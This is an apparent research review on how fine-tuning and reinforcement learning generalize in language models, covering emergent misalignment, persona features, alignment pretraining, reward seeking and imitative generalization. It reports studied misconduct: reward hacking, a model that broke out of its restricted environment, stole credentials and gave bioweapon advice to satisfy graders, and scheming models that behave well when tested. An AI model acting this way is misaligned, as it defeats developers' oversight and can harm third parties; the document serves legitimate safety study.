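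The failure is strong evidence that this kind of fine-tuning teaches a model the surface features of a setting rather than a general concept of lying. It is weaker evidence that no general concept exists, because the examples labeled as lies may not all be the same kind of behavior. In one setting, a model learned from examples in its prompt that a star marks the right answer. It then chose a wrong answer with a star beside it and gave a reasonable-sounding explanation that never mentioned the star. The researchers labeled this a lie. But the part of the model that writes explanations may have no access to what caused the choice, in which case even an honest model could not have given a better explanation.

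### Whether false reports make a model dishonest

Developers will sometimes accidentally reward false answers because they persuade the graders. If each mistake taught a model to be dishonest in general, honest generalization would be fragile. Africa and Pfau (2026), in *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, tested this with blog posts whose writers' gender is on record. Qwen 2.5 32B had to argue for each writer's gender and commit to an answer. It was wrong on 29% of 400 posts.

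They fine-tuned some copies of the model on the transcripts with right answers and others on those with wrong answers. In a second version, every copy got transcripts with sound reasoning, but half of them had the final answer reversed. They then gave all the copies other tests, including the censorship questions from Casademunt and colleagues. Training on true and on false reports had nearly the same effect. Pro-government framing fell by about 14 percentage points in four of the groups whether the labels were true or false, so the further training itself was probably the cause.

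A model that gives a wrong answer may be mistaken rather than dishonest. To check for this, Africa and Pfau selected 34 persuasive but false answers and trained a probe on the model's activity just before it began to reason. The probe identified the correct gender in 74% of these cases. Training on these answers made the model somewhat more dishonest about the censored topics but had no effect on a test of lying under pressure.

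This mildly supports the optimistic view, since a false report about one subject didn't turn into a general habit of lying, whereas the narrow training that produces emergent misalignment has broad effects. But if false reports stay confined to their subject, a model could be predictably wrong about the things its supervisors misjudge and still pass honesty tests on everything else. The evidence about belief is also weak, because there are only 34 examples and the model may not use the information that a probe can extract.

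### When no evaluator knows the answer

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* calls an agent truthful if its statements match the facts, and honest if they match its own beliefs. Even an agent with limited knowledge can always be honest. An honest agent will also be truthful if it is capable enough and knows enough about its environment. But an agent rewarded for true answers in training can still be dishonest in situations that training didn't cover.

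In every study above, someone knew the truth from another source, such as an answer key, a cipher, a list of facts or an author's profile. Checking whether a model's answers contradict each other needs no such source, but it catches only models that answer inconsistently. A human simulator would report what its supervisor believes whether it was asked neutrally, under pressure or in the third person, so researchers who took its neutral answer for its own belief would record it as honest.

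The secret-constraint setting avoids this problem because the model's behavior reveals its knowledge. The model obeys the instruction, so it must have read it. Christiano suggested similar tests with a system that plays Go and answers questions about the board, or a StarCraft player that has never read about StarCraft. The moves would show what such a system understands, and it could not rely on what people have written about the game. His main worry about the French experiment was that a model could rely on human writing, since honest explanations of French sentences are common in pretraining text. All the models in the studies above had this kind of help, because they had read a lot of text in which people answer questions truthfully.

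*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) proves that a supervisor with limited means who sees only a system's text can't distinguish an honest system from one that fabricates plausibly. This holds for any architecture, scale or training method. The proof rules out a guarantee but doesn't show which kind of system training usually produces, so it is compatible with the fairly good results from asking models about their statements. The paper proposes giving the supervisor some signal, besides the text, that the model can't control independently under ordinary training. A probe might provide one, but a developer would have to train it on questions with known answers, and whether it worked on questions the supervisor can't check would again depend on generalization.

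*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) makes that dependence explicit. During training, developers vary the evaluator from weak to strong and tell the model how good each one is. In deployment, they ask it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. The model might learn that better evaluators want answers closer to what it knows. It might equally learn what each training evaluator tended to believe, and then it would have to guess what an ideal one would think.

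## How narrow fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change behavior elsewhere

Teaching a model false reports about bloggers' gender did little to its honesty on other subjects, but some narrow training has much wider effects. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing a security vulnerability. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. According to Astral Codex Ten's blog essay *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, it told a bored user to try random expired medications, gave money-making tips that all involved theft and violence, and chose Hitler as its favorite historical figure. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

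*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts control experiments in which the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the user requested for a cybersecurity class. The original insecure-code training and the cybersecurity-class version both taught the model to write vulnerable code, but it became malicious only when the requests gave no innocent reason for the vulnerabilities.

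Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and found that it was not specific to code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and give each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They fine-tuned models on each set of answers, gave them 44 general prompts, and counted responses that showed an intent to harm or control people, or that promoted illegal or unethical acts. Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, while the correct answers did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, GPT-4o trained on bad advice about cars first suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

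How often a model misbehaves depends heavily on the model, the data and the grading. Wang and colleagues cite work by Edward Turner and colleagues in which a model with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, while 99% of its answers were coherent. In a later test of an open model, Olmo 3.1, training on bad medical advice led to misaligned answers only 4.48% of the time. Partly bad training data can also cause misalignment. In the OpenAI experiments, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers in the training data were wrong, but with code it appeared only when 75% was wrong.

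Fine-tuning must do more than wear away a model's safety training, because Wang and colleagues found about as much misalignment after fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. That version already behaved badly before fine-tuning, but only in a few narrow areas.

### Characters from pretraining

The leading explanation resembles the persona selection model, in which fine-tuning selects among characters that the model learned to imitate in pretraining. Pretrained models can infer a lot about a writer from a short piece of text. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* describes a test in which a journalist gave 143 words of a colleague's article to the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 405B. The model identified the colleague, although the article was newer than the model. Fine-tuning on six thousand vulnerable programs gives a model far more evidence about what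 sort of person would write them.

An example with invented numbers shows why the classroom request matters. Suppose a careful professional writes vulnerable code 1% of the time, a malicious programmer does so 90% of the time, and the model starts with odds of a million to one in favor of the professional. Each vulnerable program multiplies the odds in favor of the malicious programmer by 90, so four programs bring them to about 66 to 1. If a user asks for vulnerable code for a class, the professional also writes it 90% of the time, so the odds don't change.

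Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, few of which are active at once. They trained it on activity from pretraining text and found 2.1 million features. They then took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on wrong answers. They added each one to the original model's activity to see whether the model became malicious, and subtracted it from the fine-tuned models' activity to see whether they became harmless again. Ten features had the strongest effects.

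The strongest feature was most active on pretraining passages that quote morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others represented sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. Many of the features turned out to represent kinds of speakers, which is more informative than their control over misalignment, because the researchers selected them for that effect.

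In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They then searched a million web documents for the text most closely connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination, which supports the view that the characters come from human writing.

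If the theory is right, training on harmless data should also have odd effects when the data fit an unusual character. Some of Betley's co-authors trained a model to give birds their 19th-century names, such as "Brown Titlark" for the American pipit. Astral Codex Ten reports that the model then behaved like a person of that century in other ways, for instance by saying that women belong in the home. A person reading such a list of names might also infer that its writer was from that century. But training on unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, can also cause emergent misalignment, and few people would infer from such tastes that someone wanted to harm them. Models therefore seem to rely on associations that only partly match human judgment.

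### Why the model learns more than the bad habit

The vulnerable programs are evidence that their author is not a careful professional, but a thoroughly malicious assistant and a decent one with a single bad habit would both write the same code. The model's inductive bias therefore determines which of the two it learns to imitate. According to Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues argued in 2026 that general misalignment is easier to produce than narrow misalignment.

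Simplicity bias could explain why a model trained to misbehave in code also misbehaves elsewhere. If a pretrained model already has a feature for malicious characters, it can fit the training data by strengthening that feature everywhere. To misbehave only in code, it needs the same change plus a condition that limits the change to code. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that strengthening the feature takes 20 bits to describe and the condition takes another 10. A prior that halves with each additional bit then favors the general solution by 1,024 to 1.

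Without pretraining, the narrow solution would probably be the simpler one, because a network with no concept of malice would have to learn bad medical advice, bank robbery and vulnerable code as separate habits. Pretraining makes a human concept like malice short to express, as optimists about generalization expect. The bias toward simple solutions then leads the model away from the limited behavior that its trainers asked for.

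A reinforcement learning experiment supports this account. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The model became broadly misaligned, even though a reward is a single number and contains much less information than a written example. The researchers infer that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. In its written reasoning, the original o3-mini often mentioned its role as ChatGPT, while the retrained versions sometimes mentioned other roles, such as a "bad boy persona".

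The effect is also easy to reverse. After training on only 120 examples of secure code, the misaligned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.1% of the time. Training on correct health advice instead lowered the rate to 0.5%, but that model was more likely to keep writing insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Broad misalignment and writing insecure code are therefore at least partly separate, so removing one may not remove the other.

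### How far the change spreads

Li and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on harmful data gave more harmful answers to prompts closer to that data, and they object to the idea that fine-tuning turns a model into an evil character. They fine-tuned models on insecure code and on bad medical, financial and sports advice, then tested them on 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations. For each prompt, they measured how far the original model's internal activity was from its average activity on the fine-tuning prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between this distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 none. Before fine-tuning, it was −0.07.

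The result means one can partly predict, before any fine-tuning, where a model will misbehave. But for the three kinds of advice, distance may be a proxy for how open-ended a prompt is, because prompts close to the training data also tended to be more open-ended, which gives a model more room for a harmful answer. The insecure code data did not have this problem.

The format of the training data also mattered. When Li and colleagues kept the content but changed its form, for example by putting an opinion about music inside a Python function, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. They also looked for a single direction in the models' internal activity that corresponds to misalignment. In Olmo 3.1, the directions for medical and financial advice were very similar, but the insecure-code direction was unrelated to the medical one. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on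 medical advice raised its misalignment from 4.48% to 15.28%, whereas removing that model's own direction lowered it to 1.30%.

Li and colleagues also told ordinary models to act evil. On average, the harmfulness of these models' answers was almost unrelated to distance, which they take as evidence that fine-tuning does something different from changing the model's character. But the correlation varied widely between models. For Olmo, it was about the same with the evil prompt as after fine-tuning, while for Gemma 3 it was strongly positive. The study is good evidence against the idea that fine-tuning completely switches a model's character, but it is less effective at ruling out a character that appears in some contexts more than others, which would also make harm decline with distance.

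In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) now suggests describing models by the computations that influence their actions. Particular contexts can activate these computations, so on this description a model need not be consistently a villain or consistently an assistant.

### Pretraining on stories about AI

If characters come from pretraining text, what that text says about AI should matter. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. One model learned from ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed most discussion of AI, along with stories about malevolent machines such as HAL 9000. Two more learned from ordinary text with about 1% synthetic documents added. These documents showed AI systems behaving badly in one model's training data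 and behaving well in the other's.

In the test, the model had to choose between a good and a bad action in situations where an AI could, for instance, deceive its developers or avoid shutdown. One group of questions came from articles and a second came from textbooks. The researchers wrote synthetic documents about the situations in the first group only.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Bad choices, article questions | Bad choices, textbook questions |
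|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about good behavior had a large effect, which carried over to the textbook questions. The documents about bad behavior had a much smaller effect. Guessing at random between two answers would give 50%, so the models in the first and third rows may have had little preference on the article questions, rather than a strong one for misconduct.

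The model in the second row was trained with most text about AI removed, so its answers had to come largely from what it had learned about everyone else, and it made better choices. This suggests that writing about AI can be a worse guide to good conduct than human writing in general, and that models "pretrained on human text" can have quite different priors.

Differences remained after all the models went through the same fine-tuning for helpfulness and safety. With a prompt asking them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on ordinary text chose badly on 34% of the article questions, against 9% for the one pretrained with documents about good behavior. But the model pretrained with documents about badly behaved AI now did better than the one pretrained on ordinary text, so a developer can't assume that more such documents will always make the finished model worse. The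 researchers suggest that early exposure may make bad behavior easier for later training to target.

Adding the good documents only in the last 10% of pretraining also gave most of the benefit, so the method takes little compute to try. The evidence is still limited to multiple-choice questions about what an AI would do. A model can learn which answer a well-behaved AI would choose and still cheat in a long task when cheating would help it succeed.

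### When cheating in training spreads

Reinforcement learning gives a model many chances to reward hack, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that learning such hacks in realistic training environments led to other misconduct. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the gap between what the grader approves and what the task requires, which teaches a model to treat approval as a separate target.

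MacDiarmid and colleagues also used inoculation prompting, where the training instructions permit or request the hack. The model still learns to hack, but without going against its instructions, much as insecure code is not sinister when a student needs it for a class. This partly prevents the hacking from spreading to other misconduct, but it can leave misbehavior that appears only in some contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) finds that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment behind contextual triggers, so a model may pass a standard test but misbehave when a prompt contains the right cue.

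A larger Anthropic experiment shows how strong this dependence on context can be. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. They called it Hacker-Opus and considered it a plausible example of what might happen if a developer made little effort to prevent reward hacking. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organizations' systems to obtain an answer key. It did so even after describing a target as real. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorized attack.

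Hacker-Opus also gave advice on making biological weapons when this would satisfy a grader. But when there was no clear grader and no misconduct would earn a high score, it appeared aligned. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain rewards beyond the current task. Astral Codex Ten adds that it refused to help with a terrorist plot when an ordinary user asked, but Anthropic could get it to do such things by telling it it would be graded and making the grader visible.

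This pattern differs from emergent misalignment after training on insecure code. The cheating spread from graded tasks to much more serious misconduct in other graded tasks, but not to ordinary conversation. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the model may see passing its training as an innocent reason to cheat, so it can cheat without becoming malicious in general. The essay also discusses the blogger nostalgebraist's proposal that quick habits, such as a sensational writing style, carry over from training to ordinary use, while elaborate plans to win a high score do not. Nostalgebraist based this on everyday work with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, which had annoying habits but never tried to hack anything.

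How reassuring this pattern is depends on how well a model can tell when it is being graded. If the model reliably separates graded tasks from ordinary use, ordinary users are safer than the cybersecurity tests suggest. But Qi and colleagues warn that Hacker-Opus's misalignment is very hard to detect with normal behavioral tests. An agent working in a company may also face automated tests and scores that look much like those in its training.

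### What the grader wants and what the developers want

A reward seeker acts to satisfy whatever grades it, rather than its developers or users. It behaves the same way as a well-intentioned model whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. This resembles the problem of telling an honest reporter from a human simulator, but it concerns actions as well as answers. To distinguish reward seekers from well-intentioned models, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about their graders.

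Researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on different sets of synthetic documents. One set stated that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other stated the reverse. The researchers didn't put these claims in the prompt, because a capable model might recognize them as a test and choose whatever it thought the testers wanted to see.

Both copies then faced a coding task they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The researchers ran this test on models from early and late in a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that did not include safety training.

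| Belief from the documents | Early model broke its promise | Late model broke its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards task completion, leadership prefers honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership prefers task completion | 24% | 9% |

A model that followed OpenAI's leadership would have shown the opposite pattern in both columns. The late model can't simply have been inclined to break promises either, because it kept 91% of them when it believed the grader cared about honesty. Its rate of 87% was close to the rate before it saw any documents, so it may already have assumed that graders reward finishing the task.

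The trend extended beyond promises to 14 coding tests, in which the researchers gave models beliefs about trivial preferences, such as for single or double quotation marks. Later models increasingly sided with the grader against users and developers, although the strength of the trend varied between tests. When neither party was a grader, the models' choices changed comparatively little during training. In another experiment, training gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to exploit flaws in its tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

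These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can make the grader's wishes more important to a model, at least without safety training, but it is less clear how general the effect is. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a LessWrong post by vigji (December 4, 2026), reported no such effect when the same method was tried on Olmo 3, whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically graded tasks. The research group EleutherAI had trouble even producing the underlying cheating. In its *Investigating reward hacking*, no training run within its budget led to a high rate of hacks, and the measure of hacking rose five times more slowly than the reward. Reward seeking may need more capable models or much more reinforcement learning, but these are single attempts with different models and tasks.

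### Why varied training may favor reward seeking

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a trait that nobody rewards. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form,

change in average trait ∝ Cov(trait, reward),

where the covariance is taken over a model's different attempts at its tasks. It is positive if attempts with more of the trait tend to earn more. In a small simulation, a trait that had no effect on the reward rose when it happened to accompany better actions, and fell when it accompanied worse ones. If no attempt showed the trait at all, it could neither rise nor fall.

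The starting point therefore matters as well as the reward. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a related equation to predict how a model will change, based on how common a behavior is before reinforcement learning and how much advantage it brings. With one constant fitted on a single run, a version of the equation for the reward itself predicted how much each part of the reward would improve across 318 runs, with a correlation of 0.79. For a behavior that an attempt either shows or doesn't, the standard form of such an equation is

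odds after training = odds before training × e^(κst),

where s is the behavior's advantage in reward, t is the amount of training and κ is the learning constant. This has the same form as Bayes' theorem. The odds before training act as a prior, and the reward takes the place of evidence. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, draws the same comparison in its "behavioral selection model", in which reinforcement learning strengthens whatever computations lead to rewarded actions.

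A general strategy that starts out rare can still become the most likely one if training is varied enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a training run multiplies the odds of a constantly useful behavior by 100 million. Relative to having no useful strategy, a habit that helps in only one environment starts at odds of 1 to 10, and reward seeking, which helps in every environment, starts at 1 to a million. With only one environment, the habit ends at 10 million to 1 and reward seeking at 100 to 1, so the habit is far more likely. If the same amount of training is split evenly across ten environments that each need a different habit, each habit gets only a tenth of the training. Its odds rise by a factor of about 6 and stay below even, while reward seeking still reaches 100 to 1.

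The blog post *Physics of RL* presents a toy model of this kind, in which reward seeking can still become dominant if it starts out rarer, but only with more variety. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at several organizations, offers a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could test arguments about how traits spread, most of which are still qualitative.

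The argument applies to more than reward seeking, though. A reader of *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic also works across many environments. Trying to do what the developers want does too, if the graders reward it. If that strategy and reward seeking earn the same reward, the outcome depends on how likely each was at the start, and pretraining and earlier fine-tuning may well make helpfulness much more common than thoughts about graders. But every flawed grader shifts the odds towards reward seeking, because only a reward seeker fully exploits the flaw.

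In CoinRun, variety helped because a few levels rewarded reaching the coin but not running to the right. Adding more kinds of tasks can't separate what developers want from what the grader approves in this way, because the grader determines the reward in every task. As Højmark and colleagues point out, training has no reason to penalize a reward seeker that correctly predicts its grader.

### Human concepts in unintended directions

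Some people took emergent misalignment as good news about alignment, even though it is bad news about a model's reliability. Astral Codex Ten describes the hope, raised by Eliezer Yudkowsky among others, that if a few bad examples can make a model broadly bad, a few good ones might make it broadly good. Developers could then rely on the concept of goodness that a model learned from human text, without having to cover every situation.

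In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI gave a model a small amount of extra training on realistic situations that called for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and awareness of risk. According to the news site The Decoder, the model improved on 44 of 53 tests of behavior such as deception, flattery and reward hacking. Training only on health questions improved results on deception and reward hacking, and training without health or science questions improved results on health. The model was also harder to corrupt with hostile prompts or harmful fine-tuning.

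The spread from health to honesty is hard to explain unless the model has a general representation of good conduct. But this training had graders too, and most of the 53 tests can't show whether the model values honesty or has only learned that graders value it. Its resistance to hostile prompts and harmful fine-tuning is better evidence of a real change in its tendencies, because a model that only sought approval might readily follow a new source of it.

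Low rates of cheating in current models leave the same question open. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan measured how often AI agents exploited loopholes in 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, and over 10% for some models from other companies. Developers can evidently reduce this kind of misgeneralization a great deal. But a reward seeker that had learned that graders now look for cheating would also rarely cheat, unless it believed that a particular grader rewarded something else.

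The fine-tuning experiments support the claim that pretrained models generalize along human concepts. A model distinguishes a malicious programmer from a teacher's helper, and it connects old bird names with old opinions. Even reward seeking resembles the behavior of a student who studies only for the exam. But training examples often fit several human concepts, and the model can learn one the trainers didn't intend. The people who built the 80 hackable environments for production use didn't intend them to teach cheating, but cheating earned the reward, and the model found a coherent way to act on that.

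## Whether an explicit human prior is still needed

Christiano's case for an explicit human prior depends on there being important questions whose answers nobody can check, and on developers having too little reason to trust a network's answers to them. It could hold even if networks generalize well on the whole. Many people accept that this is a problem but doubt his remedy. Some expect other alignment methods to solve it as a side effect, some think pretraining has already supplied the human prior, and others would rather work on better supervision.

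### Good averages and unchecked questions

In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, Barnes said that developers will always have to train on questions they can supervise and then rely on answers to questions they can't. She saw no particular reason to believe that machine learning's implicit prior is good. She concluded that networks should generalize only where people can check the results, and that a human prior should guide the rest.

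High average accuracy on checked questions is weak evidence of accuracy on questions from a different source. If a developer checks 10,000 randomly chosen answers and finds no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that the error rate on questions from the same source is below about 0.03%. But the error rate on questions from a different source could be anything. A human simulator would pass this test and still give the wrong answer every time someone had convincingly faked the video from the vault.

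Barnes's premise is harder to defend now than in 2021. Pretraining makes language models more likely to adopt linguistic rules, and honesty training has carried over to situations it didn't cover. Developers therefore have some reason to trust a pretrained model on questions whose answers they haven't checked. Nobody knows how far that trust should go, because every test so far has used questions whose answers the experimenters knew.

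A model can change in ways that its average score doesn't show, even on familiar questions. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of reward hacking, neither it nor a comparison model gave misaligned answers on their main test, but the fine-tuned model's "toxic persona" feature was more active on the same questions. Other tests, for deception about tools, sabotage of oversight and invented facts, did find some misbehavior in models trained to reward hack.

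### A solution as a side effect

Rohin Shah, who summarized Christiano's idea for the *Alignment Newsletter* in 2020, thought an explicit prior might prove unnecessary. He agreed that the method would give an AI system an incentive to generalize as people do, but a system secretly seeking power could give human-like answers for as long as this helped it. Developers would therefore need a way to prevent hidden aims with or without a human prior, and that method might also remove the dangers of a bad prior. Shah would have preferred to avoid the explicit approach because it might be much harder than ordinary training.

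This could work against a program that predicts well only as a means to some other end. It is less promising against a human simulator, which can arise without any hidden aim when the labels contain people's mistakes. With such labels, making the model's aims agree perfectly with its training objective would produce the wrong reporter.

Most existing methods also influence generalization only indirectly. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that most modern alignment techniques work by changing the distribution of training data, which shapes a model's internal structure and how it generalizes. Inoculation prompting is more targeted. According to a 2025 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Tan and colleagues used it to make a model learn only one of two traits. But the post reports that an effective prompt can be hard to choose in advance, and that longer training sometimes weakened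 the effect. The developer must also already suspect the unwanted trait, because the prompt has to describe it.

Carlsmith hopes researchers can gradually learn to predict more generally how models behave in new situations, by training them in many ways and observing the results. Most of these experiments are safe and easy to repeat. A scheming model would spoil them by behaving well whenever it expected a test, so Carlsmith thinks developers have to eliminate scheming by some other means first. This research would show developers when they can rely on a network's own prior, but would not replace that prior.

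### The prior that pretraining supplies

The Cosmos Institute makes the strongest claim for pretraining. It holds that the normative prior a model absorbs from human text still guides the model when developers turn it into an agent. It compares agents that cut corners to overworked and undersupervised employees and students. Familiar remedies would then apply, such as clearer instructions, better review and rewards for admitting that part of a task failed.

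An earlier post with nearly the same title, *Alignment By Default* (2020), was much more cautious, giving the default path about a 10% chance of producing aligned AI. It still said one could argue that this path was more likely to work than many elaborate proposals, including relatives of amplification. In amplification, a person answers a hard question by delegating parts of it to AI systems. Christiano's imitative generalization would need amplification or something similar to handle a long Z, so even a skeptic of the default path might prefer that path to imitative generalization.

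But *Why Aligning an LLM is Hard, and How to Make it Easier* points out that a pretrained model learns to simulate every process that produced its training text, from the cooperative editing of Wikipedia to the writing of deliberately worthless posts. Later training has to select among these processes, and its examples may be consistent with several of them.

A LessWrong discussion of *Pretraining on aligned AI data dramatically reduces misalignment* centered on this difficulty. One commenter imagined an aligned AI and another that pretends to be aligned until it reads about a solution that people would use instead of training it, and doubted that any choice of training data could change the odds between them. Another replied that a pretrained model's prior over characters depends on how common they are in its training text. These points can both be right, because examples on which the two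 AIs behave identically leave the odds unchanged, while pretraining affects the initial odds and would favor the aligned AI only if the text did.

### What people write and what they would endorse

In fiction, an AI system that learns its developers are about to shut it down often resists, partly because stories need conflict. Most writers are not recommending this behavior, and many mean it as a warning. A model that learns to predict text will still learn how often fictional machines resist.

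Suppose, using invented numbers, that the machine resists in 60 of 100 such stories. A model that predicts these stories well gives resistance a probability of 60%. If someone asked the 100 authors how a real AI system should behave, perhaps 95 would say that it should accept the shutdown. The 60% reflects the prior that a model absorbs from what people write, while the authors' answers are closer to a prior that people would endorse on reflection.

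Tice and colleagues call the absorbed prior the "alignment prior", meaning the mixture of aligned and misaligned behavior that a pretrained model draws on when told to act as an AI. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, which follows up their experiments, starts from the same concern that models learn from internet text how AI systems are expected to behave. Developers can move the absorbed prior towards the one they endorse by changing the descriptions of AI in the training text, as Tice and colleagues did, but they must first decide what they endorse.

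Removing the stories about machines would not be enough, because a model could also learn to resist shutdown by learning human attitudes accurately. Carlsmith notes that humans don't let others shut them down and don't like brainwashing, and that some safety measures people want for AI would be wrong to impose on a person. Carlsmith suggests that a conscientious objector might be a better example for AI to follow, refusing to take part in something abhorrent but not trying to stop its developers from retraining it. Human writing probably contains few characters who would accept having their values rewritten.

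This difference also affects how to judge post-training. According to *Should we train LLMs to be human?*, Binz and colleagues found in 2026 that post-training makes language models' responses less human-like. The post asks whether developers intend this change and whether it is optimal. Some of it may well be an improvement, since an assistant that never loses patience is less human-like but more useful.

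Imitative generalization uses people's judgments of hypotheses instead of predictions of what they would write, so it comes closer to a prior they would endorse. But those judgments may be quick rather than reflective. On AXRP, Barnes said that such methods might need large numbers of people to follow fairly complicated instructions correctly and represent broad values. She suggested testing whether people could still do this while something tried to persuade them otherwise. Without such care, the method would make explicit a prior that the judges might later reject.

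### Better supervision

The prior is much less important when people can supply correct labels for the cases that matter, as with the labeled husky on grass and the randomly placed coins in CoinRun. Rewarding the wrong behavior can override good prior knowledge.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) tested this with two small open models trained to persuade through reinforcement learning, with a reward that depended only on the outcome. Some models received a prompt defining all the aligned and misaligned strategies. Before training, this prompt reduced the number of misaligned strategies per game by 6.2% for Qwen3-4B and 13.8% for Qwen3-8B. The effect faded during training as the models quickly returned to misaligned strategies. The paper concludes that knowing aligned strategies isn't enough to prevent hacking for long when the objective stays the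 same.

This is evidence against relying on a model's initial prior. It is weaker evidence against Christiano's method, which changes the objective by including people's judgment of each hypothesis in the score. But that judgment would also have to remain reliable under a long search for whatever scores well, and a definition in a prompt did not.

Eventually, people also can't supervise AI systems well enough on their own. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael gives the example of an AI system that writes a long report on public policy or a scientific experiment. People who don't understand the science can't give good feedback on the report without help from AI. One form of such help is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person judges between them.

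Barnes explained on AXRP why debate alone may not be enough. Suppose one debater says that a physics problem is easier to solve correctly with conservation of energy than by adding up forces, simply because this has worked better on past problems. The other debater says the opposite. To settle this, they would have to go back through the training examples, and do so again whenever a similar disagreement came up. Imitative generalization goes through the data once and records the lessons in Z, which both debaters can cite.

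On this account, imitative generalization extends supervision to questions that depend on patterns in more data than anyone can read. Better supervision reduces the number of questions that need an explicit prior, but nobody has shown that it can remove the need for one entirely.

### Objections to imitative generalization

Readers of the original proposal soon asked whether it only moved the problem, since the networks that imitate human judgments also have inductive biases and might reintroduce a strange prior. Christiano answered that people can label as many random samples of the new questions as they like, so the imitating network is used only on cases like those it was trained on, where networks do well. He acknowledged that in practice the questions would still change somewhat between training and use.

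This answer does not rule out rare failures. One reader imagined a network that learns from N human answers, then answers 10N more questions, with a 1 in 10N chance of a catastrophic answer each time. If N is 10,000, the network has about a 90% chance of giving no catastrophic answers in training and about a 63% chance of giving at least one on the later questions. Both sets of questions come from the same source, so there is no distribution shift for a human prior to correct.

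Christiano agreed that his method guarantees only good average behavior and that developers would need something else, such as adversarial training, for rare failures. He also accepted that an image classifier built this way would still be vulnerable to subtly altered pictures. But he argued that without human judgments on the new questions, developers couldn't even tell whether a given answer was good. Barnes similarly said that developers using the method would worry about occasional defection, instead of worrying that the answer to every question they can't check might be misleading.

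Another objection is that people are poor judges of what is plausible, which is why they need science. Barnes replied that science mainly adds data and measures how well theories fit it. Infinitely many theories fit any data, so scientists still use a prior when they prefer simple and elegant ones. She also argued that the best available prior is that of people with AI help, who could adopt the network's prior if they judged it better. Her reply shows that people must rely on human judgment somewhere, but not that they can judge long technical hypotheses well.

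The length of Z causes a more technical problem. If Z consists of 1,000 independent statements and each is 99% likely to be true, the chance that all are true is only about 0.004%. Most statements in a real Z would depend on one another, so people would have to judge how the statements fit together, but people can consider only a few at a time.

A fair four-sided die shows why small groups may not be enough. Let A be "the number is 1 or 2" and B be "the number is 1 or 3". Compare two possible third statements:

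| Third statement | Chance that each statement is true | Chance that any given pair is true | Chance that all three are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The number is 2 or 3" | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| "The number is 1 or 4" | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

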